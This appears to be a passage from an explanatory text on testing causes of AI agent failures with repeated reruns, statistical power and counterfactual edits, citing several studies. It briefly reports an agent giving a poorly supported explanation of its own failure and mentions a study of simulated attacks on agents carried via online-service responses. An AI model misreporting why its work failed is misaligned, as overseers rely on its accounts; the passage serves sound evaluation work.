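The ambiguous instruction made a large difference. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between about 25 and 45 failures per 100 runs. The agent's explanation is poorly supported, because a difference of two could easily be chance. The reruns don't prove that the deadline had no effect, but reliably detecting a two-point effect would take about 9,300 reruns of each version, by the formula used earlier for the test stories.

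Only five runs with a clear instruction and a deadline failed, which suggests that the deadline was not enough to cause failure by itself. If it had been, removing it would still have changed little as long as the ambiguous instruction remained, but many of the runs with a clear instruction and a deadline should have failed.

A single rerun without the deadline would probably have succeeded and seemed to confirm the agent's story. That would have been misleading, because the task succeeds 62 times in 100 without the deadline and 60 times in 100 with it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs, and different explanations of them, for the same input.

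In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test whether a single corrected step would have saved a failed run. They restart the run five times with the correction and five times with the agent's original action, then subtract the original action's success rate from the correction's. They also exclude failures that seem to be bad luck. They repeated 124 failed runs twice each and classed 78 as systematic because the agent failed at least two of the three attempts, counting the original.

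Reading more logs of failed runs doesn't replace comparing them with successful runs. All 40 failed runs had a deadline, but so did the 60 that succeeded. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give a real example from a collection of simulated attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify used that route, so the first figure doesn't show that the route is especially dangerous.

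A model can suggest which change to test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined edits that models proposed to change their own answers. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in how often the edits changed the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues automated the whole check, at a cost of roughly one or two dollars per investigation. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses (about 87%). After the researchers renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", it made the error in one of 30. Renaming only "max" reduced the error rate to 17%, and renaming only "min" reduced it to 7%, so most of the errors required both names.

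The resulting report lists both names as a cause, with the rates as evidence, along with the explanations that failed. One was that the surrounding code had confused the model, but the error was just as common without that code. An incident report could use the same format and list the deadline as a tested but poorly supported cause instead of omitting it.

The reruns of the account task don't show whether the agent generally guesses when an instruction is unclear. To test this, the company could give it ten unrelated tasks, each with an ambiguous instruction, and run every task many times, first as written and then with a standing order to ask before acting on anything unclear. If the agent fails often without the order and rarely with it, rewriting one instruction about old accounts won't be enough.
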